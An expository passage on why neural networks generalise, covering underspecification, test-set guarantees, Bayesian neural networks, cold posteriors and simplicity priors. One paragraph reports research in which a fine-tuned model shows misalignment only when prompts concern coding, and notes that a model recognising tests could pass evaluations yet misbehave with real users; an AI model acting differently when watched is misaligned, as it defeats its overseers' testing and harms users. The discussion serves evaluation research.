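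In 1992 Stuart Geman and two colleagues argued that designers would have to build the important properties into neural networks by hand, because a learner that can represent more functions needs more examples to choose among them. In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak calls this forecast completely wrong. Today's transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have even less built in than the image networks of that time. Barak thinks training a large network is more like teaching a student than fitting a curve, since a wider mix of material usually helps. That is only an analogy, but the history is good evidence that people can build a working method long before they can state its assumptions.

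### Why some assumption is unavoidable

A network can score well on a test and still depend on assumptions. Hartmann and Richter cite the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning algorithm works well for every distribution of data. Suppose every picture is labelled either cat or dog. For any learner, any training set and any picture outside that set, each possible world in which the picture shows a cat has a twin in which it shows a dog and everything else is the same. The learner receives the same training set in both worlds and gives the same answer, so it is right in exactly one of them. Averaged over all possible worlds, its accuracy on new pictures is therefore 50%, the same as random guessing.

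This average weights every world equally, like the analyst who treated all sequences of 21 tests as equally probable. Nobody believes that about pictures, so the theorem is no objection to neural networks. But it does imply that a network that labels new pictures correctly has assumptions that suit pictures, and these must come from its engineers' choices. One such choice is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, such as mirror images, with their labels unchanged.

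| Choice | What it quietly assumes | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The right rule is one that this wiring expresses easily | Train several architectures on data that fit two rules and see which rule each applies to new cases |
| Initial weights | Among the solutions that fit, one near the starting point will do | Retrain from other starting weights and compare the answers on unusual inputs |
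| Loss | Examples are independent, and an error on one matters as much as on another | Count errors separately for each group of cases |
| Optimiser and step size | The solutions that the updates reach most easily are good ones | Vary them, keep only networks that fit equally well, and compare the rest of their behaviour |
| Stopping time | What a network learns early holds more widely than what it learns late | Save copies during training and test each on new kinds of input |
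| Data augmentation | Certain changes never alter the right answer (true of mirrored cats, false of the letters b and d) | Show people the altered inputs and ask for labels |
| Choice of data | Regularities in the collection will persist in use | Test on data that other people collected elsewhere |

When several sets of weights fit the training data equally well, the optimiser and the initial weights can determine which set a model learns. For example, a model with two weights might output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Because the inputs are equal, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. Training that starts from (0, 0) therefore ends at (1, 1), while training that starts from (1, −1) ends at (2, 0). If the second input later drops to 0, the first model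 predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the general version of this result in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. When a model is linear in its trained weights and these start at zero, gradient descent on squared error converges to the perfect fit with the smallest weights, even without weight decay or any other stated preference for small weights.

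For larger networks, researchers have to find such preferences by experiment. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) does this with networks that classify strings of symbols. The training data allowed more than one rule, such as checking that the symbols nest properly or only counting them. Among networks with at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, an older recurrent architecture consistently applied the nesting rule to new strings. Transformers treated new strings differently depending on their depth and the use of weight decay, but their width made no significant difference. These results are close to a list of the assumptions built into each design choice, but only for one small task. Researchers would have to repeat the work on language to learn whether depth has the same effect there.

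Other training choices affect how much a network's accuracy depends on the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained hundreds of thousands of networks to sort small photographs into ten classes, changing only the seed between runs with the same settings. The standard deviation of true accuracy between runs was about 0.52 percentage points after four passes through the data and 0.033 after 64. Doubling the best step size made the variance in true accuracy about five times as large. Removing augmentation and removing 80% of the training pictures each lowered average accuracy to 87.5%, but the networks trained without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance in their test scores as those trained on fewer pictures. Jordan does not know why augmentation has this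 effect.

The choice of data can mislead every network in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious spots. Ink predicted cancer in the training data, and any network that ignored it would have scored worse on a held-out test. That link would disappear if patients used the classifier before seeing a doctor.

### What 10,000 test cases guarantee

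The held-out test gives a guarantee that requires no knowledge of any of these assumptions. Suppose a finished network is wrong on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use. Engineers test it on n cases drawn independently from the same distribution, and it gets a fraction p̂ of them wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far apart the two fractions are likely to be:

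$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.0136 for 10,000 cases. At least 95% of such test sets will therefore give an error rate within 1.4 percentage points of the true one. The formula has no prior, and the margin doesn't depend on how many weights the network has or whether anyone understands them. It holds for every possible error rate. If the true rate is near 16%, the usual approximation gives a narrower margin of about 0.7 points.

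Engineers who pick the best of fifty designs by test score need a 1.9-point margin to cover all fifty at once. Picking by score can also be pointless. Among the 60,000 networks that Jordan trained longest, the best scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. But the quarter that scored best on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so the choice of run made almost no difference for familiar photographs.

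Breiman wrote that the theory of algorithmic models makes only one assumption, that the data are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. Without that assumption, the guarantee that testing provides fails. If 10% of the inputs in use are of a kind missing from the test, a network with a true error rate of 1% on familiar inputs could have an overall error rate anywhere between 0.9% and 10.9%. Testing it on more familiar inputs would not narrow that range.

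### Equal scores, different behaviour

Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, with new random weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of how the inputs determined the output. Breiman worried mainly about which picture a scientist should believe. Underspecification is a greater worry for anyone who wants to use the network, because solutions with about the same test error may behave differently on data unlike the test set.

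McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples. On 9,815 standard test cases, all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, so the test gave no good reason to prefer any one of them.

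The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose a shortcut, which is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across copies. The average was 19%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so most copies had learned the shortcut but relied on it to very different degrees. Results were fairly consistent in five of the six main categories of new sentences. The large differences came in the sixth, where the words overlap but the implication fails.

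D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in systems closer to real products. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on these. A larger model, first trained on 300 million images, was more accurate throughout. Its copies varied less than the standard classifier's on pixelated photographs but more on photographs with altered contrast, where the standard deviation was 1.9 points. Changing the brightness affected the spread much less for both models.

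They also fine-tuned ten copies of a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth. The evidence was weaker for a system that classifies skin conditions, because chance in the choice of test cases could explain most of the variation between skin types.

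These experiments are old and their models are small by current standards, but the effect still appears in newer, larger models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, used audiobook recordings to adapt a speech-recognition system built on a language model with two billion weights, with six random seeds. On held-out audiobook recordings, the share of words the system got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points between seeds. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, it differed by up to 8.57 points, and the best seed on audiobooks was the worst on Common Voice. A version with eight billion weights varied less on Common Voice, by 2.66 points across three seeds, compared with 0.06 on audiobooks. Training on a larger and more varied set of recordings reduced the dependence on the seed for most of the fairness measures,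 but training for longer on the same recordings did not.

Size may help in other settings. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger language models grew more alike across seeds late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Predictions converged sooner for common words than for rare ones, as one would expect if models converge where they have plenty of examples. Some shifts in the data also produce smaller differences than McCoy found. When Jordan tested 1,000 image classifiers on sketches instead of photographs, the standard deviation of their true accuracy rose more than sevenfold, from 0.034 points to 0.257, but remained small.

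Writing the model down does not prevent underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic model in which the unknowns are the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease and the average duration D of an infection. Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.2 per day with a D of 10 days gives growth of 10% a day, and so does a β of 0.6 per day with a D of 2 days. But the model predicts that about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. If an analyst fits the model to the early counts by gradient descent, the forecast depends on the starting value of D.

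The data in this example came from the model itself, so misspecification is not the cause. However, epidemiologists can see from the explicit formula that they need D, and they can get it from studies of patients. A prior expresses this kind of outside knowledge. McCoy's 100 networks had no labelled quantity that someone could look up.

### Broader tests and monitoring in use

The natural reply is to test more widely, and D'Amour and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Engineers can report results separately for each group of cases, collect new data under different conditions, or change one feature of an input and see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. For example, recolouring a few black cats white would distinguish Hanada's two cat classifiers. Engineers can also retrain with several random seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when small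 networks trained on addition were tested on longer numbers, the runs split into successes and failures, so a single run would have been a poor guide to how well the method works.

After release, monitoring can catch problems that nobody thought to test for, and each one can become a new test. This helps considerably with a photo classifier, whose mistakes are frequent, minor and easy to see. It works less well when people learn the right answer late or never. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) adds that tests of single answers miss some failures, such as a model that answers correctly but leaves users unable to verify its answers.

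Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After ten thousand clean tests, that limit is about one in 3,300, and supporting a claim of one in a million would take about three million. For the part that passed 20 tests, the exact limit is 14%. The analyst with the Beta(1,99) prior could estimate a failure rate of 1/120 only by drawing on experience with other parts. Similarly, in *Bayesian statistics and machine learning*, Gelman recommends machine learning when training data are plentiful and resemble the test data, and Bayesian inference when data are sparse and the model has a lot of structure.

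A fixed set of extra tests can also miss weaknesses specific to one network. D'Amour and colleagues analysed very wide networks with a random, fixed first layer. They showed that, for any such network, a small shift in the inputs could roughly triple its error while barely affecting another network with the same test score. The harmful shift depended on the random weights, so a network would usually pass a test that exposed the weakness in another. D'Amour and colleagues chose these shifts adversarially, and such shifts may be rare in ordinary use.

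*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a less artificial case, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model gave no misaligned answers under the standard evaluation, but it still gave many when its instructions concerned coding. If a mention of code can trigger the behaviour, then in principle anything else that distinguishes real use from a test could too. A model that could recognise tests might pass every test its developers added, and monitoring would reveal the problem only after the model had misbehaved with a real user.

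## Neural networks given an explicit prior

McCoy's 100 copies of BERT scored almost alike on the standard test but gave different answers on new sentences, so an engineer would have little basis for choosing which one to release. The engineer can avoid this choice with a Bayesian neural network, which keeps the same architecture but puts an explicit prior on the weights and averages predictions over the full posterior. If the weight settings that fit the training data give different predictions for a new input, the averaged prediction becomes less certain.

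### Averaging over many networks

1. The engineer fixes the architecture and gives every weight a prior, usually an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and the same standard deviation.
2. The usual loss supplies the likelihood, which together with the prior determines the posterior.
3. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for millions of weights, so the computer draws a collection of settings w₁, …, w_S that represents it approximately.
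4. For a new input x, the computer runs all S networks and averages their predictions:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

The earlier model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, in which both inputs were always 1 in training and the output was 2, is small enough to solve exactly. Suppose there are 100 such examples, and the assumed output noise and the prior on each weight both have a standard deviation of 1. In the posterior, the sum of the weights is 2.0 ± 0.1, but the distribution of their difference is the same as in the prior, because the examples give no information about it. The model therefore predicts 2.0 ± 0.1 for the input (1, 1) and 1.0 ± 0.7 for (1, 0). Ordinary training gave 1 or 2 for the input (1, 0), depending on the starting weights, with no indication that the data did not determine the answer.

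For real networks the posterior is out of reach, and Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe the main ways to approximate it.

| Method | What the computer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | Gives each weight its own Gaussian and adjusts the centres and widths to bring the whole as close to the posterior as possible | Ignores correlations between weights |
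| Laplace approximation | Trains one network as usual, then puts a Gaussian around it that is narrow where the loss is steep and wide where it is flat | Covers only the surroundings of one solution |
| Deep ensemble | Trains several networks from different starting weights and averages their predictions | Leaves out the spread around each solution |
| Sampling (Markov chain Monte Carlo) | Moves the weights about at random, so that the time spent in any region is proportional to its posterior probability | Slow, and may miss important regions |

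### A prior on weights, not on behaviour

The Gaussian prior is popular because it is easy to compute with, not because it expresses anyone's beliefs about the weights. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that this convenient choice is not neutral, since the prior always affects the posterior. But it is hard to tell how the prior affects the network's behaviour, because there is no formula for the functions that a given prior on the weights favours, except in special cases such as the limit of infinitely wide layers.

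A prior predictive check gives some idea of what a prior on the weights implies about a network's outputs. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew weights for a 20-layer image network from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and tested the resulting networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each random network assigned high probability to the same few classes for practically every photograph. One might classify almost everything as a frog or a truck, and another almost everything as a ship. The ten classes were about equally probable when averaged over many draws, so the prior looks harmless unless single draws are examined. The fifteen modest coefficients in Gelman's example had the same unintended effect.

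An engineer who gives a network a prior with "mean 0, standard deviation 1" has stated an assumption in full but learned little about what it implies. For example, a reader can't tell from those numbers whether the network will classify a white cat as a dog.

### Sixty million passes through the data

For a long time nobody knew whether disappointing results came from the Bayesian model or from crude approximations to it. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reports an attempt to remove as much of the approximation as possible, however much computation that took. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that treats the posterior as a landscape in which more probable settings lie lower. The computer gives an imaginary particle a random push, simulates its slide across the landscape for a long time, and then normally records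 its position as the next sample, but it rejects some moves to correct for errors in the simulation.

On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step used all 40,960 training photographs. The researchers used 512 specialised chips and drew 720 usable samples. The run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data, whereas Wenzel's team trained an ordinary network in 200 passes.

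The Bayesian average labelled 89.6% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 83.4% for a single network trained by SGD and 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 such networks. It also did best on film reviews. This is good evidence that averaging over the posterior helps on familiar inputs. However, the comparison left out data augmentation, which has no clean interpretation as a likelihood. Wenzel's ordinary network, which had a similar architecture, scored 92.2% with augmentation and the full training set, so this simple technique may improve accuracy more than a nearly exact posterior does.

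The samples also provided a standard for judging methods that need less computation. Separate runs of the sampler gave the same label to 94% of the test photographs. The ensemble's labels matched the sampler's on 91.5% of the photographs, compared with 88.8% for mean-field variational inference, even though many researchers regard ensembles as the non-Bayesian alternative.

The exact form of the prior made little difference. On the film reviews, three differently shaped priors gave accuracies of 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9%, and a wide range of standard deviations worked well. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture does more than the prior on the weights to determine which functions the network favours. This makes choosing the wrong Gaussian less of a worry, but it also undermines the reason for stating a prior, since most of the inductive bias then comes from the architecture,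 which nobody has translated into beliefs.

### Why colder posteriors predicted better

A year earlier, Wenzel's team had found that the posterior itself seemed to be the problem. They raised it to a power, using a temperature T:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[\,p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\,\big]^{1/T}$$

Setting T = 1 gives Bayes' rule. A "cold" posterior has T below 1 and is more sharply concentrated. The posterior at T = 1/10 is the same as the one obtained by entering every training example ten times and dividing the variance of the Gaussian prior by ten. In Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, the networks improved when the data had more influence, whereas Grünwald and van Ommen had repaired a misspecified model by giving the data less influence. On CIFAR-10, predictions were much better at temperatures below 1/10 than at T = 1, where the Bayesian average did worse than one network trained by SGD.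 On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Earlier researchers had often cooled their posteriors without drawing attention to it, and in one case the cooling came from a programming mistake. Wenzel's team knew of no published Bayesian network that performed well at T = 1.

If the model is right and the computation exact, T = 1 gives the best predictions on average. If a cold posterior predicts better, that points to a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the approximation. Wenzel's team checked the approximation first. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the model itself, their sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and did best at T = 1. They then suspected the prior, partly because the random networks made such lopsided predictions and partly because the cold posterior's advantage grew with the size of the network. But no choice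 of standard deviation for the prior removed that advantage.

Izmailov and colleagues attributed the effect to data augmentation. Mirrored and shifted copies give the network more to learn from, but each photograph still counts only once in the formula, so the posterior stays wider than it should. When they ran Wenzel's code without augmentation, the effect disappeared for photographs. Augmentation can't explain the effect for film reviews, because Wenzel used none there. Izmailov's team found that T = 1 worked best for the same review network, but they had changed both the sampler and the prior, reducing its variance from 1 to 1/40, and either change could account for the difference.

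Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, built models that include augmentation in a valid likelihood, and cold posteriors still did better.

Another possible cause of the cold posterior effect is how the likelihood treats labels. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that the usual Bayesian neural networks assume far more label errors than standard benchmarks contain. Laurence Aitchison has suggested that the way people assemble these benchmarks contributes to this mismatch. If collectors keep a photograph only when three people independently give it the same label, that label provides roughly as much evidence as three ordinary ones. Counting it once understates the evidence, and cooling the posterior partly corrects for this. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural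 Networks* (2023), modelling label noise correctly reduces the cold posterior effect but doesn't eliminate it.

Noci and Roth (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, showed that selective data collection, augmentation and a bad prior can each produce the cold posterior effect on its own. They do not expect the effect to have a single cause or a simple fix.

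More recent work has again questioned the approximation, at least for the methods that most people use, which need little computation. The two-weight model shows how such methods can go wrong. Mean-field variational inference treats the weights as independent, so it cannot represent a posterior in which their sum is certain and their difference is not. Its best fit gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of the exact 0.7, which understates the uncertainty about each weight. But for the familiar input (1, 1), the variance of its prediction is twice the exact one, because the errors in the two weights no longer cancel. With 100 inputs that always move together, the variance would be almost 100 times the exact one.

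*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for linear models. On inputs like the training data, the approximation's average predictive variance is larger than the exact posterior's, and changing the temperature can correct it. In the two-weight model, T = 1/2 gives the correct variance for (1, 1). But for (1, 0), the approximation's standard deviation was already only 0.1 instead of 0.7, and lowering the temperature shrinks it further. So a temperature chosen using inputs like the training data can make the network more overconfident on inputs unlike them.

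In November 2026 Cheng and colleagues compared four families of prior across several approximation methods, three image collections and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth, without data augmentation. For any one method, the four priors gave nearly identical curves. The strength of the cold posterior effect depended heavily on the method, and was pronounced for mean-field variational inference but weak for ensembles whose members repel one another in weight space. They kept the settings within each family fixed, so a prior designed for the architecture might still matter. But for these methods, a cold posterior that predicts well is poor evidence about whether the prior was wrong.

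### A hundred pixels that were always black

The nearly exact posterior did poorly on corrupted images, a situation for which people had often recommended Bayesian networks. This was a more serious problem than its temperature. When Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR-10 test photographs in 16 ways, the Bayesian average's accuracy fell to 70.9%, about the same as a single SGD network's and six points below the ensemble's. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a single network trained to the most probable setting of its weights.

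Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced much of this to the prior. In the MNIST digits, some pixels near the border are black in every image and so have the value 0. Take such a pixel k, with weight w_k in the first layer. In every training example the network multiplies w_k by 0, so the likelihood is the same whatever w_k is. If the prior treats w_k as independent of the other weights, written w₋ₖ, the posterior splits into two factors:

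$$p(w \mid D) \propto \big[\,p(D \mid w_{-k})\, p(w_{-k})\,\big] \times p(w_k)$$

The data appear only in the first factor. The posterior for w_k is therefore exactly its prior, however many images the network has seen.

Now suppose that the network is in use, and dirt on the scanner gives 100 such pixels the value 0.5. With a prior standard deviation of 1, a linear output changes by

$$\Delta = \sum_{k=1}^{100} 0.5\, w_k, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\Delta) = 100 \times 0.5^2 \times 1^2 = 25$$

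which is noise with a standard deviation of 5. The most probable setting has w_k = 0 for all 100 weights, because a Gaussian prior peaks there and the data don't object. Its output doesn't change at all.

Suppose the output is the log-odds that a digit is a 7, and that it was 3 on the clean image, which is a probability of 0.95. One draw from the posterior might now give log-odds of 8 and another −2, which correspond to probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.12. The average probability over all draws is about 0.71. This linear network becomes less confident but keeps its answer, because the noise is as likely to raise the log-odds as to lower them. In a deeper network, the errors no longer cancel. A common kind of hidden unit outputs 0 when its sum is negative and otherwise outputs the sum. If its sum was 0 and now has noise of standard deviation 5, its average output rises from 0 to about 2, and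 the later layers receive values unlike any in training.

The same argument applies to any combination of inputs that never varies in training. In the two-weight model, x₁ − x₂ was always 0, so the difference between the weights stayed at its prior. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on MNIST by adding noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The most probable setting lost little accuracy, while the Bayesian average became much less accurate. On foggy or brightened digits, one Bayesian network was no more accurate than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90%. Ensembles are more robust here because each member is close to a most probable setting. This depends mainly on weight decay, because without it the unused weights would keep their random starting values. Cooling the posterior to T = 1/100 improved accuracy under some kinds of noise but reduced it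 on brightened or striped digits.

The derivation requires only the prior and the fact that some pixels never varied. An engineer could have done it on paper before training anything, and predicted both the existence and the size of the noise. No one could have done the same for McCoy's copies of BERT, because nobody had written down their assumptions. Although the explicit prior made the failure predictable, the researchers found it by experiment and explained it afterwards.

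This led them to a replacement prior that gives the first-layer weights a small variance in directions where the training inputs don't vary. If the weights on the 100 black pixels have a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1, the noise falls from 5 to 0.05. In most of their tests, the new prior made Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles on corrupted images, though on photographs with altered contrast the single most probable setting of the weights still did better.

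The new prior adds the assumption that an input which never varied in training doesn't matter. This is sensible for the black pixels at the border of a scanned digit, but not for a warning light that happened to stay off throughout the training data, because the model should be very uncertain when the light comes on. The Gaussian prior treats the two kinds of input alike, and the training data can't be used to tell them apart, so the distinction has to come from someone who knows what the inputs represent.

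### Larger networks and the case for continuing

Papamarkou and 24 co-authors think the field should continue because the need for reliable uncertainty estimates has grown. They show chat assistants from January 2024 answering a simple chemistry question wrongly and with great confidence. A system that could measure its own uncertainty could pass a difficult scan to a doctor or request the most informative new data. They also expect priors to help when data are scarce, as they did for the part with 20 passes. They concede that the amount of computation required is a major obstacle and that scientists with demanding problems still tend to prefer other Bayesian methods. The dead pixels are another reason for caution, because wide uncertainty about an unfamiliar input helps only if the prior that produced it was sensible.

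Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, report that sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as training, but now takes about as long as training if the sampler starts from networks that ordinary training has already found. They collect results for networks with 11 million to 218 million sampled weights. On CIFAR-10, the 11-million-weight network scored 91%, compared with 90% for an ensemble. The largest case is a small part of Llama 3, a language model with eight billion weights. Sampling made the model much better at recognising unfamiliar text, but raised its loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40.

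Two other papers further reduce the computing resources required. *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (Schlager, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) reuses information that the training algorithm normally discards, which lets the sampler skip its warm-up. On tables, photographs and text, its networks are slightly more accurate than ensembles, and the quality of their probabilities improves by a larger margin. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) builds each layer's weights from two much smaller tables of numbers and puts the probability distribution on those tables. This needs up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble of five networks and improves the detection of unfamiliar inputs, though ensembles sometimes give better probabilities on familiar ones.

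Prediction is still slow, because the computer has to run every sampled network on each new input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that this takes up to 1,000 times as much computation as running a single network, and they call for research on compressing the samples. They acknowledge that the benefit for language models that write freely is still unclear, and consider the case stronger for models that choose among fixed answers, as in medical triage. They also defend the plain Gaussian prior because networks using it now perform very well. That argument is fair for familiar inputs, but faster samplers alone won't solve distribution shift, because better sampling brings the computer closer to the exact posterior, in which the weights of dead pixels remain random.

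### A prior over theories

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal to put the prior on theories that people can read. Their "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain its data, then answer questions by weighing those theories. It would not pursue goals or act in the world. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

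One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for AI systems that act. Before such a system carries out a plan, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the plan causes serious harm and block it if that probability is too high. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, and the plan has a 90% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other, averaging over them gives 45%, which is enough to block the plan. A system that kept only one theory might keep the one that predicts no harm and let the plan go ahead.

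A prior over theories would be much easier to criticise than a prior over weights, because a person can judge whether a theory is plausible. But there are too many theories to list, so the plan relies on neural networks to approximate the posterior. Those networks would have their own inductive biases, and if they failed to generate a dangerous possibility, the estimated probability of harm would not include it.

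## The view that random weights already act as a prior

The networks in Bengio's proposal would have inductive biases that nobody wrote down. A group centred on Oxford, including Guillermo Valle Pérez, Chris Mingard, Joar Skalse and Ard Louis, thinks such biases already act as a prior. They define a function's prior probability as how often a network with random weights computes it, and find that this prior strongly favours simple functions.

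Wenzel's team had seen something similar when their random networks gave almost every photograph the same few labels, which they took as a sign of a bad prior. But a function that nearly ignores its input is about as simple as a function can be, and the Oxford group thinks a bias towards simple functions is the main reason neural networks work on new data.

### How the choice of parameters creates a prior

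Suppose a device has two settings, a and b, and is "on" when their product exceeds 0.5. Someone picks each setting at random, with every value from −1 to 1 equally likely. The product can exceed 0.5 only if a and b have the same sign, which happens half the time. Their sizes must then also multiply to more than 0.5, so

$$P(\text{on}) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{0.5}^{1}\left(1 - \frac{0.5}{a}\right)da = \frac{1}{2}\,(0.5 - 0.5\ln 2) \approx 0.077$$

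Another device has a single setting c, also random between −1 and 1, and is on when c exceeds 0.5, which happens 25% of the time. Both devices can be either on or off, and both have flat distributions over their settings, but one is on three times as often as the other.

The difference affects what we should conclude from evidence, even though nobody intended either device to favour "off". Suppose a sensor that is right nine times out of ten reports that the device is on. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is on is 43% for the device with two settings and 75% for the device with one.

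In a neural network, the settings are the weights. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights θ to the function f_θ that the network then computes. If p(θ) is the distribution of the random weights, the implied prior is

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[f_\theta = f]\; p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the weights produce f and 0 otherwise. P(f) is therefore the share of weight space that computes f, with likelier weights counting for more.

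### Counting the functions of seven inputs

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured such a prior in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 zeros and ones, one output for each combination, describes each function completely, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) such strings. They drew the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

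In ten billion draws, the frequency of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(89r), so the most common one appeared about once in every 89 draws. If all functions were equally probable, that many draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. Changing the distribution of the random weights made very little difference to these frequencies.

The common functions were all simple. In theory, the complexity of a string is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. No algorithm can compute this in general, so the researchers used a Lempel–Ziv measure, which counts the distinct patterns found while reading the string. A string of 128 zeros scores 7, and random-looking strings score up to about 180.

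They expected this result because of a general bound on the outputs of simple maps:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f) + b}$$

Here K(f) is the estimated complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The bound holds because an efficient code gives short names to common things. A function that appears once in 1,000 draws needs a name of only about ten bits, and anyone with a description of the network can work out the function from the name. A common function therefore has a short description, so it can't be complex, but a simple function may still be rare. The argument also doesn't prove that a network's prior is uneven, only that if it is, the most common functions must be simple.

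### What happened when the prior changed

A network that favours simple functions might still succeed for another reason. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by changing the prior and observing the effect on the network's errors. They used ten layers of 40 units with the tanh function, which maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. In such a network, if the spread of the random weights, σ_w, is large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs.

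Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of the same paper, work out the extreme case in which the width, depth and σ_w all go to infinity. Every function then becomes equally probable. This is the same prior as that of the analyst who gave equal probability to every sequence of 21 tests, so the network can't learn anything about new inputs from old ones.

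For the 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues estimated each prior from 100 million random draws. With σ_w = 1, the prior was close to that of networks in ordinary use, and the random functions were spread fairly evenly over the range of complexity. With σ_w = 8, nearly all of them were complex, but the prior still favoured simplicity. They estimate that it made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function.

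This was not enough because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−αK), the total for all functions of complexity K is proportional to

$$2^{K} \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

With α = 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally probable. With α = 0.9, any one function of complexity 20 is about 10²⁷ times as probable as any one function of complexity 120. But a random draw is still 1,024 times as likely to have complexity 120 as complexity 20.

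The researchers then trained networks on target functions of varying complexity. Each network learned the right outputs for 64 of the 128 inputs and had to predict the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than guessing. On simple targets, networks with σ_w = 8 made many more errors than those with σ_w = 1, and typically learned functions more complex than the target. On very complex targets, both did badly. In one experiment with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, networks with σ_w = 1 never learned a function with complexity above about 70, while those with σ_w = 8 never learned one below it.

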